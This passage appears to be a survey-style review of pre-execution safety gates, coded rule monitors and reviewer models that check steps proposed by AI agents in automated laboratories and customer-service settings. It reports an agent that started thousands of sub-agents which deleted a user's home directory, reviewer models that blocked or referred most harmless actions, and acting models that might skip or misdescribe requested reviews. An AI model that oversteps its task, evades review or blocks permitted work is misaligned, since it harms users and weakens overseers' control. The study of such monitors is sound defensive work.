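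*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate for robots in general that can authorise a task, reject it, or defer to a human when critical information is missing. Deferring works well if someone is available and the questions are rare enough to get proper attention. During an unattended overnight run, a deferred task has to wait until morning.

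Blocking a step isn't always safe once a process is under way. If a gate blocks every new command during an exothermic reaction, it may also block the command that turns on the cooling. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the block with a preset response, such as returning a heater to a safe temperature. They also keep the devices' own interlocks, which can stop an action however confident the model is. Before a step starts, failing closed can simply mean doing nothing, but for a running reaction, someone who understands the chemistry has to decide in advance which equipment should stop and which should keep going.

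## Turning written laboratory rules into automatic checks

A gate can enforce only coded rules, but most laboratory rules are sentences in manuals, protocols and data sheets. If no coded rule covers a hazard, the gate's chance of detecting it, r, is zero.

People usually write automatic checks by hand. *LabGuard* instead trains a language model to translate written laboratory rules into checks, and tests those checks on a simulated laboratory robot.

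### One rule, from sentence to verdict

One example is the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, releases toxic chlorine gas when mixed with hydrochloric acid. The translator turns the rule into six fields.

| Field | Value for this rule | Use in the finished check |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Selects the checking function |
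| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | Tells the function what to look for |
| Condition | The destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance | Supplies the test to apply |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix | Determines when the check runs |
| Severity | High | Sets the priority in the log |
| Response | Block | Determines what happens after a violation |

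The rule on hydrochloric acid's data sheet says to keep it away from bleach but doesn't name the acid. A chemist reading the data sheet would know which chemical the rule covers, but a translator given only that sentence has to identify the chemical some other way. If it picks the wrong one, the check will apply to the wrong bottle.

A compiler, which is ordinary code, then turns the fields into a monitor, a small program that checks proposed actions. For this rule, the compiler selects a function that looks up both substances in a registry and treats them as incompatible if either one's entry lists the other. It rejects a translation if a field is missing, a substance isn't in the registry, or no existing function can test the condition.

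Suppose a proposed action would have the robot pour hydrochloric acid into a flask of bleach. The rule covers pouring, so the monitor runs. It reads the contents of both vessels from a live record of the laboratory, finds the pair in the registry and blocks the pour. If the flask held water, the monitor would allow the action. The third possible verdict is to modify the action, for example by slowing an arm that would move too fast. This stage uses no language model, so the same action in the same recorded state always gets the same verdict.

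The monitor doesn't simulate reactions. If nobody has listed two substances as incompatible, it lets the robot mix them.

### How many hazards the monitors caught

The developers started with 203 rules. Of these, 71 came from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from PubChem hazard statements, 50 from experts who wrote them for robot controllers, and 20 from chemical safety references. Paraphrasing expanded the rules to 812 annotated examples. Five people with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed them. The developers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these examples and added pattern matching to help it recognise substance names.

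They then replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, with monitors compiled from different translations.

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 1 |
| Pattern matching alone | 34 | 9 |
| Trained translator | 41 | 7 |
| Correct labels written by hand | 54 | 4 |

The first row is odd, because a system without monitors shouldn't catch anything. Some of the catches in the other rows may therefore be unrelated to the rules.

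The hand labels show the best that this rule language could do. They caught all 54 unsafe scenarios that the existing types of monitor could handle. The other 16 needed new types, such as one that tracks a reaction as it heats up, so no translation could have caught them. For the trained translator, r is thus the product of two shares:

r = (54/70) × (41/54) ≈ 0.77 × 0.76 ≈ 0.59

That is close to the result for the weaker gate in the earlier example, which stopped 12 of 20 hazardous steps. Perfect labels would raise the number to about 15. But these shares depend on which scenarios the developers chose. A laboratory that mostly moves liquids between known containers might have few hazards that the rule language cannot express.

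Even the perfect labels caused four false alarms. A correct translation of a rule can still block harmless work if the rule is too broad or the checking function is too crude.

The translator caught almost as many unsafe scenarios when the developers kept one whole source out of training (58.2%, down from 58.6%), even though its score for reproducing the condition fell from 87.5 to 20.4 out of 100. Their explanation is that the translator mainly has to recognise when a rule applies, after which the human-written functions and the registry carry out most of the check. This is plausible for the bleach rule, since the registry already pairs bleach with the acid. Recognising the rule wouldn't be enough for a temperature limit, because the translator also has to take the number from the sentence.

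### The fall from 39.5% to 23.8%

*LabGuard*'s most prominent result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% of simulated episodes "after monitor compilation". Both figures come from runs with monitors, although the wording could be read as comparing runs with and without them. The monitors in the 39.5% runs were compiled from the output of Qwen3-8B before training, and those in the 23.8% runs from the output of the finished translator. Pattern matching alone reached 34.2%, so the untrained model was a weak starting point. The comparison is good evidence that better translation leads to better monitors, but it doesn't measure how much safer monitors make a laboratory than having none.

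A controlled pouring test does include a baseline without the safety layer. The developers tested a weak robot policy in a scenario designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, with 30 episodes for each configuration. With the full safety layer, task success rose from 10% to 40% (from three episodes to 12), and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. Much of this gain didn't depend on translated rules, because a filter with fixed limits on joint positions and speeds, which doesn't read any written rules, achieved 30% success and 0.9 violations per episode by itself.

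The scoring of violations also relied on the safety layer's own rules. The main text describes the judge in the pouring test as independent of the safety layer, but according to an appendix, the developers replayed each episode through the same compiled monitors. In the ordinary simulated tasks, the safety layer itself logged the violations. Neither method would record a hazard that the rules omit, so the true number of violations could be higher.

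In those ordinary tasks, the layer changed fewer than 0.5% of the robot's control steps. A control step is a fraction of a movement, and an episode of the pouring test had about 500 of them, so 0.5% could still mean two or three interventions in an episode of that length. Success rose in all 14 tasks, by 0.6 to 13.4 percentage points, though the largest gains were in tasks where results also varied by about ten points between repeats.

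All of this took place in simulation, where the program has an exact record of what each container holds. The developers say that use in a physical laboratory would require further tests with sensor noise, calibration errors and real robot dynamics.

### Rules that code can't check

Automatic checks have a similar limit outside laboratories. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements for agents in customer service, cars and medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 (74%), all but five of them with simple checks, such as comparing a tool's inputs with a record. The other 33 concerned the agent's tone, unsupported statements, the order of a conversation or matters of common sense. Language models generated the medical requirements, so the 74% is only a rough guide to what a real organisation would want to enforce.

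*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) distinguishes rules that code can check from rules that require judgment. In its banking example, code can check whether transfers to one person have exceeded a daily cap by adding up the amounts, but deciding whether an email contains personal information requires a judge that may be wrong. In a laboratory, code can likewise check "do not heat above 80 °C", but "ensure adequate ventilation" requires judgment because it depends on the substance, the amount and the room.

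A developer can often reword a vague rule so that code can check it, but the rewording changes the rule. In one example from Hong and colleagues, an agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer uses the exact word "compensation", but this would turn away a customer who asks for money back. "Add the acid slowly" could become a limit of one millilitre a minute, which would be needlessly slow for a dilute solution and perhaps too fast for a concentrated one. Setting that limit is a new safety decision, so a chemist should make it.

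The rules that the compiler rejects need attention too. If a rejected rule was a prohibition, the gate has no monitor for it and fails open, letting the forbidden step through. Leaving out a permission makes the system fail closed instead. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated rules about who may use which records. The system that enforced their rules couldn't test conditions such as "after registration closes", so in one strict version they left out every conditional permission, and the system denied access. Laboratory safety rules are mostly prohibitions, so someone should go through the rejected rules and assign each one to a person or a reviewer model.

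### How a language model's mistakes get into a fixed check

A rule that does compile can still be wrong. If a language model mistranslated it, the gate will apply the mistake every time. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) warn that a translator may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support or misstate a condition. Their proof that an agent can't break the coded policy assumes that the policy matches what its writers intended.

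*AgentSpec* (2025) describes rules that OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote for household robots and self-driving cars. Asked to turn "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into code, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule about lit candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one, and its rule on what may go on a stove burner missed a kettle filled with wine. Its rule for driving in fog or rain applied the speed limit only to the fast lane. The household rules still caught 95.6% of the unsafe test cases, and the driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

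The pouring ban arose partly because the original sentence didn't specify what to avoid. A person who wrote the rule by hand solved this by listing the things that may get wet. The ban is the easiest of these mistakes to notice, because the robot stops working. The mistake in the candle rule would go unnoticed until a lit candle ended up in the wrong place.

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes more of these silent errors. In an experiment with a model from January 2024, three translated rules ran and looked plausible but were wrong. One contained a check that was true regardless of the facts. No one noticed the errors until the paper was being written. Newer models translate better, but the same kind of error will be just as hard to see when it occurs.

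It is hard to say how often current models make such mistakes, partly because the usual score, which counts only exact matches, is too strict. On rules from an unfamiliar source, *LabGuard*'s translator reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time, but some of the mismatches were harmless, since "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" mean the same thing. When Habib and colleagues translated access rules, their translations exactly matched a human's for 30% to 64% of sentences, depending on the dataset, but a blind review found that 95.7% were faithful to the source sentence. Access rules are probably easier to translate than chemistry rules, so more than 4.3% of laboratory rules may well be mistranslated.

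The registry that the rules rely on can also contain extraction errors. Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, asked four models to copy information from ten safety data sheets into fixed fields. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 84% of the fields right and missed 14% of those it should have filled. These models are well out of date, but if a laboratory filled its registry this way, a missed incompatibility would have the same effect as a missing rule.

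### Finding the wrong rules before the robot does

Checking that a rule is well formed does little to show whether its meaning is correct. An earlier system from Habib and colleagues' group used five structural tests, such as checking whether two rules contradict each other. When the researchers planted errors of meaning, such as replacing access to one identifier with access to a patient's whole record, the tests caught 9.2%.

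Their newer system translates each finished rule back into English and asks a language model whether the source sentence states it. This check flagged 10.5% of the 714 sentences for human review and found 26 of the 31 faulty translations, so about a third of the flags were real errors. If the same rates held for *LabGuard*'s 203 original rules, a reviewer would reread about 21, correct seven or eight and miss one or two. The bleach rule would probably be flagged, since its source sentence doesn't mention hydrochloric acid. The flag would be useful even though the translation is right, because a chemist should confirm where the acid came from.

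*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combines back-translation with a check that repeated translations of the same sentence agree, and produces no rule when the result looks unreliable. Ordinary code is better than language models at finding structural faults. In a test reported in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), static checks found every planted fault in sets of explicit rules, while language models reviewing code and prompts that contained 64 rules noticed an unreachable rule in only two or three cases out of ten.

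None of these methods finds hazards missing from the written rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for vetting agents' tools, recommends that someone other than the rule-writer devise test scenarios. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, when they tested hand-written rules for the Hein Lab, an automated chemistry laboratory in Vancouver. They drew the rules from three months of robot commands, checks already in the laboratory's scripts and its researchers' advice, which took priority when the sources disagreed. A colleague acting as a novice programmer then introduced 16 faults into scripts for a low-cost copy of the laboratory.

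The rules caught eight of the faults. One fault they missed involved a robot arm carrying a vial. The rules used the length of the empty arm, so the vial hit the platform before any alarm. The revised rules caught 12 faults and a simulator caught one more, with no false alarms. These later figures are inflated because the team revised the rules after seeing the same faults. Still, the exercise shows that rules written by experts can also start with an r near 0.5, and that deliberately trying to break them is a good way to raise it.

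People also make mistakes when they set up the system. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment in configuration files, and the team spent another four finding errors, including a minus sign in a robot position that should have been positive.

### Correcting and updating a rule

An error in a written rule is easier to find than an error in a model's case-by-case judgement. Suppose an agent proposes the same forbidden transfer 100 times in a year. A model that judges each transfer afresh, with a 5% error rate, will let about five through at unpredictable times. A translated rule with a 5% chance of being wrong also lets through five on average, but it will block either all 100 or none. If untested, the bad rule is the more alarming failure, but a single simulated transfer before work starts will always expose it. The same test would expose the model's weakness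 only one time in 20.

The correction is also easier to confine to one place. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a system for checking contracts against company policy, describes a case where a reviewer reworded one faulty question and left the rest of the rule unchanged. In another case, the rule was sound and the reviewer recorded an exception for one contract. If a laboratory monitor blocks a harmless pour, the reviewer has to work out whether the fault is in the translation, the registry or the record of what the flask contains. Loosening the rule because of one mislabelled flask would weaken it for every later experiment.

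US laboratories already have people who could do this work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines a Chemical Hygiene Officer as a qualified employee who gives technical guidance on the laboratory's written safety plan. According to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, employers must review that plan at least once a year. An officer who cannot read code could still compare a back-translated rule with the original sentence, while a programmer maintains the checking functions.

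Reviewing the coded rules once a year is probably too infrequent, because an automated laboratory can add a new substance or instrument in any week. The registry should be checked and the test scenarios rerun after each addition. Linking every coded rule to its source sentence, as Habib and colleagues' system does, makes it easier to find the monitors that need updating when the manual changes.

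## Reviewer models that examine every step

Some laboratory rules need judgement that fixed code can't supply. As a compromise, code can send every proposed step to a reviewer model and hold the step until the model returns a verdict. This guarantees a review, so g can still be 1, but r depends on how well the reviewer model recognises hazards.

### How one review works

The best-described example comes from *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), which tested reviewers for agents that operate a desktop computer. Each reviewer receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the next proposed action. It labels the action "allowed" if the action advances the task, "unrelated" if it is harmless but off-task, and "unsafe" if it could do damage that the task doesn't require, such as deleting the wrong files.

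Code carries out an action only if the reviewer allows it. If the reviewer gives either of the other verdicts, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes a different action from the same state. If the reviewer refuses three proposals in a row, the run ends, so this design fails closed.

In the dye task, the reviewer would receive the instruction to colour every other row, a record of what each well holds, and a request such as 200 microlitres of blue dye for row C. It could refuse a request for row B as unrelated to the instruction, and a request that would make a well overflow as unsafe. But it could detect the overflow only if the record listed the dye already in the well.

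### Single actions and whole tasks

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan first tested reviewers on 324 separate actions that people had labelled. The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of them correctly. Going by its published scores, it wrongly blocked about three of the 80 allowed actions and wrongly approved about 24 of the other 244. Even if all 24 were unsafe, it would have stopped about four fifths of the 128 unsafe actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse, blocking about 30% of the allowed actions.

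The reviewers performed poorly when the danger depended on the surroundings. Gemini was right on half of the 58 actions from such tasks. Approving every action would have scored 53%, because 31 of the 58 were allowed.

The full-task test used 45 desktop tasks, each with a tempting unsafe shortcut. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds history from other sites, which the agent should leave alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the tasks with and without Gemini as the reviewer.

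| | No reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after three refusals | – | 2 |

The reviewer prevented two of 17 unsafe results by making one run safe and halting another, but it also halted a run that had been safe. A reduction of two is small enough to be due to chance.

The gap between four fifths and two in 17 probably arises because a competent agent avoids most of the dangers it recognises, so the unsafe actions it does propose are mostly ones whose danger is hard to see. The reviewer also has trouble seeing these dangers, even though Gemini and Claude come from different companies. A reviewer's score on a general set of hazards will therefore tend to overstate r for the hazards that a particular agent produces.

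### What happens after a block

Sah and colleagues studied how reviews affect the rest of the task. They ran 165 simulated airline and retail tasks three times each on GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the first design, the model's calls ran without review. The second added a planning stage and a reviewer, and the third also gave the reviewer the company's written policy. The same model planned, acted and reviewed.

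In one airline task, the agent tried to change a booking before verifying the customer's identity. The reviewer rejected the call and explained why. The agent then asked for a passport number or an email address and ZIP code, and completed the task properly. The loop is meant to produce corrections like this, but it rarely did.

| Model and domain | Completed, no reviewer | Completed with no violation, no reviewer | Completed, reviewer with policy | Completed with no violation, reviewer with policy |
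|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Reviews barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed tasks still contained a violation. Giving the reviewer the written policy didn't help much either. GLM-4-9B did slightly better when the reviewer didn't have the policy, completing 5.3% of airline tasks and 4.4% of retail tasks without a violation.

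These results are hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the reviewer intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in retail. If it had stopped nearly all violations, the completed tasks should have contained few. Sah and colleagues also mention only three safety rejections for this model in retail. The 94.1% probably covers a narrower set of violations than the final audit, which also counted invented customer details, so it isn't a good estimate of r.

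The recovery rate, the share of episodes that succeeded after at least one block, ranged from about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B in airline tasks to almost zero for safety rejections in retail. Sah and colleagues conclude that agents can't find a compliant alternative once the reviewer has stopped them. Their own comparison weakens this explanation, because the models failed most tasks even when they weren't blocked. Across the two reviewed designs, episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. Success fell to 7.7% in episodes with both.

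Over 95% of the refusals were isolated, and the agent's next proposal passed. In 28 episodes the reviewer refused three times in a row, and the program then let the last proposal through. A laboratory shouldn't copy this fail-open rule, but it applied too rarely to explain the poor results.

In the study, agents with a reviewer started more slowly. GPT-OSS-20B completed 16.0% of airline tasks within five turns without a reviewer and 9.3% with a reviewer that had the policy. By 15 turns, the figures were 22.7% and 22.0%. The "horizon" in the study's title is the number of turns an agent may take, so the experiments don't show how the trade-off changes with task length.

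The two designs with a reviewer used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simple one. Sah and colleagues call this increase the "verifier tax", though part of it comes from the added planner.

### When the acting model decides whether to ask

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a separate guard model and a set of written safety lessons that grows after each task. The guard reviews actions, but the agent's prompt calls the safety checks "optional" and lets the acting model decide whether to request at least some of them. Before a consequential action, such as sending, deleting or deploying something, the model must decide whether the action is authorised and feasible before calling a tool named CheckGuard. Other passages mention actions that the guard withheld, so some reviews may also run automatically.

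To the extent that the model itself calls the reviewer, the review is a prompted check. The model may not ask for a review, may describe the action inaccurately, or may disregard the verdict, which the prompts treat as advisory. Failing to ask is the most serious of these weaknesses, because a second opinion is most useful on steps that look routine to the model.

An agent can also stop following the instruction to ask during a long run. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, one participant described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which "forgot all the instructions" and deleted the user's home directory.

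Letting the model choose which actions to submit also limits what the guard can learn. Cheng and colleagues retrain the guard on records of its past calls, each with the proposed action, the verdict and later feedback, so it can't learn from actions the model never submitted. A gate that checks every action would record them all, including the ones the model thought harmless.

The system still performed well on 1,024 test tasks, many of which included an attack on the agent.

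| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| With a fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| With a fixed guard and growing lessons | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| With a retrained guard and growing lessons | 14.0% | 76.1% |

The fixed guard prevented many unsafe outcomes, but completion on the attack tasks fell from 2.1% to 0.2%. The written lessons account for nearly all of the later gain in completed tasks. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare optional calls with a compulsory review of every action, so the table can't show how much safety the optional design loses.

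### Checks written for the action at hand

A reviewer with only a general instruction to look for danger may refuse too many actions. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the job between two copies of a model. The first writes a short list of checks for the proposed action, starting from lists that worked for similar actions. The second carries out the checks, using tools if necessary, and deletes any that are redundant or would block legitimate work. If an agent proposes to move a file, for example, the list might include whether the destination already has a file of that name, which the second copy can check with a tool.

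With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, this method let through 95.6% of harmless operating-system actions, compared with 50.0% for a plain reviewing prompt. It missed 5% of the actions that were dangerous only because of the surroundings, while the plain prompt missed 20%. Some of this advantage may come from the tools, which let the reviewer inspect the system instead of guessing.

For a pour, this kind of reviewer could check the laboratory's record to see what the receiving flask holds. The weakness is that a model can also delete a needed check. Results could also depend on the order of the cases, because the stored lists carry over from one case to the next. Across three orderings, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini averaged 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. Accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost unaffected by the order.

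### Reviewers in chemistry

No published study appears to have tested a reviewer model on each step a lab agent proposes. Related work measures other skills. For example, *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) has models classify laboratory scenes as hazardous or not and instructs them not to infer future actions.

The closest test, *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), covers whole synthesis plans before a run. It uses 34 published procedures, each with three versions of the local laboratory records. The right answer is to approve the plan if the records support it, ask a person if a decisive fact is missing, and reject the plan if a record contradicts it. For example, one plan calls for 120.5 millilitres of a reagent solution. That is the right amount at the expected concentration, but at a lower one it supplies only 41.7% of the target.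 If the certificate omits the concentration, nobody can tell whether the amount is right.

One study compared a single reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a committee of specialist models and with ChemTriage. ChemTriage makes a model link each requirement to a record, and usually calls Sol only if a cheaper model finds no clear failure.

| Reviewer | Sound plans approved | Missing facts referred to a person | Contradicted plans rejected | Average time per plan |
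|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.6% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 160 s |
| Committee | 51.7% | 14.3% | 75.9% | 1,203 s |
| ChemTriage | 38.2% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 130 s |

Sol's high score on missing facts is misleading, because Sol also referred 81% of the sound plans to a person. A laboratory would soon ignore such a reviewer. ChemTriage did better, but it still held back more than 60% of the sound plans. Of the 64 unsound plans that both finished reviewing, ChemTriage wrongly approved six and Sol wrongly approved four.

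When the models judged one quantity at a time, they were right in at least 93.8% of cases and noticed every missing value. But when they reviewed a full plan, they had trouble deciding which facts mattered before the run. For example, an early ChemTriage review asked for X-ray data on a product that didn't exist yet. Some of the holds counted as needless may have been sensible, though, such as one about an unverified filling limit for a sealed vessel.

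Ordinary code can also undo a good review, as it did in one of the committee's cases. The plan's temperature, time and reagent amounts were all below what the published procedure required, and the model that combined the specialists' reports recommended rejection. The program discarded objections that didn't cite a record in the required form, which left none, and approved the plan. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the case, the program returned "approve" whichever verdict they gave it. A gate that uses a reviewer model therefore needs tests of both the model and the code that handles its verdict.

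### For and against a reviewer

The best argument for a reviewer is that it can flag a hazard no one has written down. The monitors in *LabGuard* stop a robot from mixing two substances only if someone has listed them as incompatible, whereas a language model may have learned about the reaction in training. In the self-driving laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), coded checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. The paper suggests adding a chemical-safety agent to review the experiment before a person approves its limits.

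How much a reviewer adds depends on how many of the hazards missed by the rules it catches. Suppose the rules stop 12 of 20 hazardous steps. A reviewer that catches 70% of the other eight would raise the total to about 18. If it catches only two in 17, as in the desktop tasks, the total would rise to about 13. Nobody has measured in a laboratory what share of the hazards missed by the rules a reviewer catches.

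Shared blind spots could limit how much a reviewer model helps. In the chemistry test, Sol and ChemTriage both erred on 19 cases and gave the same wrong answer on 18 of them. Some overlap is expected because each case has only two wrong answers and ChemTriage itself uses Sol. Still, the result suggests that a second check by a closely related model adds little. A reviewer with different information, such as a live record of the flasks, would probably help more.

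A smaller problem is that a reviewer model can give different verdicts on the same case. Zhang and colleagues ran 64 numerical cases three times each at temperature zero, and the verdict changed at least once in about 11% of them. If one of the three verdicts differed in each of those cases, about 7% of all pairs of verdicts on the same case disagreed, which is close to the top of the range Weng and colleagues found for safety judgements in general. A laboratory can limit the harm by keeping a refusal in force until the agent changes the step or a person overrules the refusal.

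At 130 seconds each, 1,000 reviews would take 36 hours, though a single step should need less reading than a whole plan. A two-minute review adds little to an overnight reaction but would make routine pipetting impractical. A sensible arrangement is to run the coded rules first, since they are fast and the reviewer should not be able to override their refusals. The reviewer can then examine the remaining steps, except for routine operations exempted by code.

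## What enforcement does to safety and task success

A gate that stops every hazardous step is of little use if the agent can no longer finish its work. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from experiments that ran the same agents with and without enforced rules. Nearly all of them tested the agents on customer service, office work or artificial puzzles.

### The same policy in the prompt and in code

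*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) came close to comparing a prompted check with a hard-wired one, using 50 simulated airline tasks. The agent's instructions contain the company's policy, but the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even a forbidden one. For the comparison, the researchers added four short pieces of code that examined each proposed change before it took effect. One read the booking record and blocked any cancellation that the fare rules didn't allow. The agent received the reason for the block and could try something else.

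With blocking, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini, now an old model, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. For GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that was not repeated. Blocking could raise success because a task counted as successful only if the final booking records were right. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the records were wrong although no tool had reported an error.

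In one task, the customer tells a false story to get a cancellation. Agents without gates solved it in at most one of 16 runs, and agents with gates solved it in all 16. A sterner prompt would probably not have helped, because the model knew the rule and believed the customer. It might have helped with the other failures, but Reddy and colleagues didn't test one.

The gates varied greatly in quality. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired, while a gate on baggage changes was right twice in 42. Removing the cancellation gate lowered task success, and no other removal did. In one task, the agent repeatedly hit the same block and failed all five runs. Gates brought no gain on retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes. A laboratory whose instrument functions already enforce their limits would likewise gain little from repeating them in a gate.

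### Warning the agent or ending the run

Elkoussy and Perez used their synthetic arithmetic tasks to test two ways of responding to a rule violation. They ran seven models 360 times each in three settings. In the first, the models worked unaided. Under "block-and-warn", code blocked a call that broke a rule and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", three violations of the same rule ended the run. Compliance is the weighted share of rules that the finished trace satisfies.

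| Model | Compliance, unaided | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers, unaided | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
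| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance in five of the seven models and raised average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 40 points for Gemma-4-31B and 23 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but fell for the other five models.

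With enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro became more compliant but much less accurate. Without it, the model passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of steps, yet nearly always reached the right answer. The rules came from a single reference solution for each task, so they evidently forbade other orders that also worked. Some laboratory rules about order prevent accidents, such as the rule to add acid to water and never the reverse, but others only reflect one chemist's preference, and enforcing those lowers task success without improving safety.

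Soft-block lowered average accuracy from 65% to 52%. Elkoussy and Perez write that it was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in their figures it was worst for three models by compliance and five by accuracy. Ending a run prevents the agent from correcting itself and leaves all later required steps undone. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy was 78.6% when it could continue after a block and 32.5% when repeated violations ended the run, so many of its mistakes were correctable.

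The compliance score counts a step left undone as a violation, just as it does a forbidden step taken, so soft-block may be safer than its score indicates. A run that ends before the robot has dispensed anything is only a nuisance. But Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a procedure can itself cause harm.

Models repeated a blocked call unchanged after only about 2% of warnings, ranging from 0.2% for rules about which branch to take to 4.1% for rules about a call's inputs. This is weaker evidence of obedience than the low rate suggests, because any other next call counted as compliance. Gemma-4-26B almost never repeated a blocked call exactly, but it hardly followed the warnings. It set off more than 260 per run on average, though a single call can break several rules.

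### Forbidding a step and securing a required one

A gate can easily enforce a hazard check that must come before dispensing, because it can block dispensing until the check has run. A duty that no later step depends on, such as neutralising the waste before the experiment ends, is harder to enforce, because the agent hasn't broken the rule while it can still comply. Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave such rules to the scoring after the run. An agent that did nothing would comply with a gate made only of prohibitions.

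*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles both kinds of rule. Claude Opus 5 first translates a manual into formal logic. For each point in a task, an algorithm then works out which calls would break a rule or make a later breach unavoidable, and which would help to fulfil an outstanding duty. During the task, code blocks the bad calls, quotes the rule and names a call that the agent could make instead. It also reminds the agent of its outstanding duties and prevents it from finishing while any remain.

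In one example, a manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking a business trip. If the agent tries to book a train first, the system blocks the booking and returns an instruction to call the distance check. If the agent checks the distance and then tries to stop without booking the trip, the system blocks that too. In the MANTRA tasks, however, the system let the agent finish after 25 calls even if duties remained.

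For a hazard lookup, a simpler solution is to have code run it. Guidance is more useful for duties that need a choice, such as picking a suitable waste container. The gate in *LabEvolver* reports the model's error but leaves the model to find the remedy.

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on three benchmarks covering eight domains. In four of those domains, they also compared it with three other guards. The table averages the single-run success rates of four open models across the four domains.

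| Guard | How it works | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent has only the manual | 46% |
| DynaGuard | A reviewer model judges each call | 36% |
| Progent | Code checks rules that a model rewrites during the task | 46% |
| AgentSpec | Code checks fixed rules | 50% |
| MENTOR | Code checks fixed rules and suggests a permitted call | 65% |

The comparison with AgentSpec is the most informative because the rules for both systems were produced with the same translation procedure. The extra 15 points probably come largely from the guidance, although MENTOR's rule language is also richer. In one task, the customer asks for a business-class seat that the manual doesn't allow. AgentSpec blocked that booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard did worse in another task, where it misread the manual and so blocked 50 calls in a row, including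 harmless lookups.

Gains were less consistent for stronger models. The share of airline tasks that GPT-5.4 mini passed five times out of five rose from 34% to 61%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 55% to 64%, which could be due to chance. The size of some gains is also uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent unshielded scores. Qwen3's unshielded score on the company tasks is 45% in the main results and 28% in an appendix, compared with about 63% with MENTOR.

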